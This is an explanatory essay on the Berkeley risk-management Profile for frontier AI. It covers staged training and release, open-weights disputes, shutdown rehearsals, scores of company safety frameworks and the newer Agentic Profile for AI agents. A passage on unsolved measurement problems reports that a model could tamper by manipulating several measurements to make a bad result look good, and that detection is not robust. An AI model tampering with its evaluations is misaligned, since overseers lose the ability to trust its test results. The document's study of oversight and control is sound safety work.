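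Heron's predecessor took 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and Heron needs 5 × 10²⁵, 25 times as many. The company could therefore train two smaller models first, with 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Together they add 48% to the computing needed for Heron, though the company may recover some of this by selling them or by cancelling a poor design early. A log of each training run, with a test report dated before the next run began, would show that the company had followed the advice.

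The rule could miss abilities that come from better training methods or new tools, which can make a model more capable without much more computing power. Raman and colleagues note that intolerable risks don't necessarily require large training runs. The Profile partly addresses this by also recommending tests after increases in data or model size.

Other controls under Manage 1.3 include using trusted training data, limiting what a model can do on the live web, giving it no more access than it needs, and telling customers which uses are forbidden. Under Manage 2.3, a company needs a plan to respond to unforeseen risks, recover from them and, if necessary, withdraw the model. Manage 2.4 covers shutting a system down. A developer might arrange a direct line to the data centre so that the operator can cut power to the hardware on request. Records of a rehearsal would be better evidence than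 the plan alone, because a rehearsal can reveal problems such as unanswered calls.

Under Manage 2.4, the developer should also release first to a limited group or provide access through an online service it controls, so that it can detect misuse and respond. Evidence of this would include the conditions for moving to each wider stage and usage data showing that the developer met them before widening access.

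### The dispute over open weights

A developer can close its online service but can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise developers of models near the frontier to release the weights only after a period of controlled access in which no substantial harm has emerged. The developer should also have enough confidence in how it manages the remaining risks, which they expect to be particularly difficult for the largest models. They cite Grok-1, which xAI offered through controlled access before releasing the weights, but say they don't know what safety tests xAI did.

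The Profile also sees "great value" in open-source software and access to AI systems, including for users' own safety and security. Outsiders can examine an open model and adapt it without depending on the company that made it. The Profile says developers can provide many of these benefits in other ways, such as by publishing more information or opening smaller models. Those alternatives are reasonable for outside review, but less so for a hospital that wants to run a highly capable model on its own computers and keep patient data there.

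The strongest objection concerns marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and others have proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, given existing threats and defences. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one disadvantages legitimate users and may do little to stop the criminals.

Raman and colleagues accept comparisons with the internet but call it a "slippery slope" to justify one open release by pointing to the last. Each model could be only slightly more dangerous than the one before while the total danger kept growing. This is a good argument against always using the newest open model as the baseline, and a fixed baseline would solve the problem. The argument is less persuasive when the new model is no more capable than several already public. The Profile itself allows a moving baseline, since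 developers may judge whether an open model is near the frontier by comparing it with other open models. As those models improve, a model that would once have needed a staged release may no longer need one.

The choice of release makes a large difference for Heron because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model, while customers of an online service can do so only if the company lets them. When a red team fine-tunes Heron on material about network intrusions, 57% of novices using it complete the break-in, 27 points more than with the internet alone. Experts complete it 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also exceeds the stricter limit that the Berkeley paper suggests for open weights, which is 55%, halfway between the experts and the novices with only the internet.

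### Disclosure and the decision to proceed

Govern 4.2 covers reporting, much as in the 2022 paper. Many of the details should appear in a system card, a public document about a model's abilities, tests and limits. Auditors can see details that are too sensitive to publish. An auditor with access to the risk register could compare it with the system card and ask about any serious risk that appears only in the register. Other outsiders can at least check whether the card lists the tests, the testers and the limits the company used.

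The developer uses the results of the other steps to decide whether to go ahead (Manage 1.1). It should make this decision before each major stage or investment, including before a large training run and before release. By the time a model is ready, the company has spent most of the money and has a strong reason to find the risks acceptable. The evidence to look for is a signed and dated record that covers each of the other steps and explains what result would have led the developer not to go ahead.

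In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (June 2025) wrote that new models had started to approach thresholds set largely by AI companies, and that "we must learn how to say no to future AI releases". But the Profile leaves the final release decision to the developer and requires no outside approval. If a company has never refused or delayed a release, its models may all have been safe, or its reviews may be too weak to stop an unsafe one.

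Heron's developer decides to offer the model through its online service, without letting users fine-tune it, and to keep the weights private. The company also has to protect the weights from theft, because a thief could fine-tune Heron as the red team did, and the company couldn't shut that copy down.

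## How the guidance has been tested, used and criticised

### The authors' own tests

Before publishing the first version of the Profile in 2023, the Berkeley team tested a draft on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all then new. For each model, they rated how fully the developer had carried out each step as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" if they found too little information. They explained every rating in an appendix. In their article for Tech Policy Press, they acknowledged that they had used only public information and had applied the guidance to finished models, whereas a developer would apply it while building one.

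In *Future Proof?*, an October talk, Barrett (2023) listed the test as part of the drafting process, along with several workshops, two public drafts and comments from more than 70 people. For version 1.1, the team ran a second retrospective test on newer models and published it separately from the Profile.

Such tests can show whether outsiders can judge the steps at all. If a step is rated "unclear" for model after model, either companies don't publish the evidence or the step is too vague for any evidence to settle. Either would be useful to know when revising the guidance. But the rating doesn't distinguish a company that did the work privately from one that did nothing. The raters had also written the guidance, so they knew what each step was supposed to mean, while someone outside the project might read it differently.

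The tests can't show that following the Profile makes a catastrophe less likely. A company could earn a high rating for red-teaming even if its testers missed the model's most dangerous ability. A decade without a catastrophe would also be only weak evidence that the guidance worked. Suppose 12 developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and following the Profile would halve that chance. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 30% if none of them followed it and about 55% if they all did.

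Better evidence would come from records that only developers have, such as records of how often a risk-register entry led to a new test or a red team's findings delayed a release.

### Citation, borrowing, use and legal effect

Other researchers cite the Berkeley work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists what is presumably the Profile among independent proposals for managing the risks of advanced AI. Two of its 29 authors, Nada Madkour and Jessica Newman, work at CLTC, so this is partly self-citation. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), a paper on AI agents, cites the Agentic Profile. These citations show that researchers know the guidance, but not that anyone uses it to manage a model. Even a reference in the Playbook would not show that, because companies can ignore any of NIST's suggestions.

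Borrowed content is harder to trace, since ideas have moved in both directions. Barrett and colleagues based some of their guidance on what OpenAI, DeepMind and the AI company Hugging Face were already doing, and copied passages, mostly word for word, from NIST's Playbook and generative AI profile into version 1.1. If a company's safety policy now resembles the Profile, either the company or Berkeley may have borrowed the idea from the other. NIST published its generative AI profile eight months after the first Berkeley Profile, so NIST could have drawn on Berkeley's work, but similar advice about red teams wouldn't prove that it did. Distinctive wording or an explicit credit would be much stronger evidence.

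None of this shows that any developer has adopted the Profile. Organisations that build large models commented on the drafts, which is a sign of interest, but they may not follow the guidance. A company could provide convincing evidence of adoption by stating that it uses the Profile and describing how it carried out each of the nine steps.

The Profile also has no legal force. Barrett and colleagues published a document that matches its steps to provisions of the EU AI Act and other rules. This may help a company prepare for those rules, but following the Profile doesn't guarantee compliance. They finished version 1.1 of the Profile before the EU completed its code of practice for general-purpose models.

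The guidance could still gain legal force through a company's own promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they manage severe risks. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company wrote Berkeley's steps into its framework, it could be liable for ignoring them. That risk also gives companies a reason to leave the steps out, or to add "where appropriate", because a vague promise is harder to break.

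### How companies' own frameworks score

Stelling and her co-authors, all at the research organisation SaferAI, provide the most detailed comparison of company frameworks with established risk management. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (fulfilled to the highest possible standard). One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

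The evaluators' benchmark comes from a 2025 framework by Campos and colleagues, not from Berkeley's guidance. That framework adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and three of its authors also worked on the evaluation. The evaluators disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, a company that came third, write its own framework.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
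|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
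| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

Companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 54% according to the evaluation's summary, or 51% according to its results table. The totals differ because the best achievable score for analysing and evaluating risks is given as 39% in one place and 28% in another. The higher figures seem more plausible, because OpenAI's own score in that column was 28%, and the lower figure would mean that no other company beat it on any criterion there.

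Several criteria overlap with the Profile's guidance, so the scores give a rough idea of how far companies are from following it. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, the subject of Map 1.5. Nine scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. Seven scored zero on internal audit, one of the Profile's three lines of defence. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%.

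The two approaches differ less on the release decision. Stelling and colleagues criticised companies for leaving the final decision to their executives, with little independent oversight. The Profile recommends that risk and audit teams report to the board, but it also leaves the decision to the developer.

The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks and exclude system cards and research papers, so a company with good internal practices but a short framework would score badly. A company can also fail to do what it promised. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. Anthropic scored 75% for promising regular external reviews, but those reviews cover only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

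Rankings also depend on the method. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Some scores are already out of date because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework that SaferAI had assessed.

### Should it stay voluntary?

The most obvious objection to the Berkeley guidance is that companies can ignore it, or follow it only until it becomes inconvenient. The history of companies' own frameworks supports this. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August it had dropped the commitment and said only that it might show qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's third framework, unlike its second, allowed it to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether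 to deploy it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, though unlike the other two it explained its reasons at length.

The Berkeley authors largely agree with the objection. Writing in late 2023, soon after the leadership crisis at OpenAI, they warned that voluntary commitments are fragile when they depend on executives' support. To support their call for mandatory standards, they pointed to two bills then before Congress that took a similar approach. Barrett also recommended penalties for non-compliance and mandatory testing before release, including for models whose weights anyone can download.

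One argument for keeping the rules flexible is that a company with fixed limits could lose ground to less careful rivals, though that is a better reason to bind every company. The more serious argument is that the methods are immature, so a law could force developers to keep using tests that turn out to be poor. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring records without prescribing test methods. A developer would have to set a limit before testing, keep a risk register and explain its release decision, but could change how it tests as the science improves. The Berkeley guidance would suit such a law fairly well because many of its steps are designed to produce written records.

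### Length and cost

Version 1.1 of the Profile has 86 pages before the references. Companies are also expected to use it alongside the NIST framework and Playbook, or an equivalent, and to have separate guidance on ordinary information security. To make this more manageable, the Profile comes with a short introductory guide and treats only nine steps as the minimum.

The main answer to concerns about the cost of following the Profile is that most of it falls on the few companies building the largest models. That is reasonable, but the Profile also applies to developers of any size and to research projects. A university group that trains an open model may not have the staff to run three lines of defence or the budget for 100 hours of expert red-teaming in each field of concern.

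The words "as appropriate" let such a group do less, but an auditor has no clear basis for deciding whether, for example, one afternoon of red-teaming is enough. Separate minimum requirements for models of different capability would help, though someone would first need a reliable way to sort the models by capability.

### What risk managers still cannot do

Some of the guidance depends on measurements that nobody can yet make well. In 2023 Barrett gave interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, as an example of a field without effective evaluations. He advised tracking such gaps and choosing safeguards that do not rely heavily on properties nobody can yet assure. For instance, a developer that can't tell whether a model is honest might restrict what the model can access.

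By version 1.1, the list of unsolved measurement problems included tampering, in which a model manipulates several measurements at once to make a bad result look good. The best detection method the team cited was not robust. Tests of situational awareness were more successful, and all 16 models in one study scored better than chance. But the team wanted to know much more about what such scores mean before telling developers how to act on them.

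Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorted the unsolved problems into three types: disagreements among experts about the science, conflicts between AI developers' practices and established risk management, and failures to do what experts already agree on. As an example of the third type, standards call for listing misuse cases, but most organisations do not do so systematically.

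The conflict with established practice is clearest in decisions about acceptable risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set limits on what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues argued that this is only a stand-in for the harm the model might cause.

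AI developers can't simply adopt aviation's figure. Aviation engineers check it by estimating how often each part fails and combining the estimates, rather than by flying a plane for billions of hours. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. This calculation depends on the failures being independent, but AI models tend to make the same mistakes as one another. A general-purpose model also has no fixed set of uses, so a failure rate measured in one setting may not apply in another.

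Companies also disagree on what baseline to compare a model with. Some use human performance, while others use their own previous model or a competitor's. European transport regulators face a similar choice and require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That rule works less well if the state of the art is getting more dangerous.

Assigning responsibility is also difficult. The Profile divides tasks between the model's developer and the companies that build on it, but Ziosi and colleagues found little practical guidance on where to draw the line when systems combine parts from several suppliers. Cost–benefit analysis, the usual tool for weighing a model's benefits against its risks, works poorly when uncertainty is deep or harms have no price. The nine steps include making and recording this decision, but they can't supply an agreed method for making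 it.

*Open Problems* offers no solutions, and its authors do not claim to have found every problem. Two of them, Madkour and Newman, helped write the Profile, so the paper is not an independent assessment of it. Their involvement perhaps makes the paper more telling, because they are acknowledging a long list of things that risk managers don't yet know how to do.

### From single models to agents

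The Profile focuses on individual models and the companies that train them. This made sense in 2023, but a model that can browse the web, spend money and give tasks to other models poses risks that are hard to see by testing it in isolation. In February 2026, Madkour, Newman, Deepika Raman, Krystal Jackson, Evan Murphy and Charlotte Yuan published the Agentic Profile to address these risks.

According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the new profile sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from direct human control to observation only. Oversight should increase with autonomy, and agents at the top two levels need emergency shutdown, detailed activity logs and strict control over what they can access. Evaluators should test agents both individually and together, because an agent that is safe on its own may contribute to harm in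 a group. For instance, one agent's false statement can spread as others rely on it. For agents whose reasoning people cannot adequately check, the profile recommends strict outside limits, as if the agent were untrustworthy.

The Berkeley team acknowledges that agents may do too much, too quickly, for people to review. They expect managing agents to cost more than managing general-purpose models, and they worry that competition will lead some companies to spend too little on it. Some safeguards also create new risks. Detailed logs help investigators reconstruct an accident, but they can amount to constant surveillance of the people who use the agent. The team recommends logging only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting the logs and limiting how long companies keep them.

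In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* called the Agentic Profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents, but criticised its controls as too vague to restrain them. The criticism seems partly right, although some controls are concrete, such as requiring a person to approve an agent's external communications. The critic was also promoting a rival catalogue of 48 controls, and offered no test results showing that they work better.
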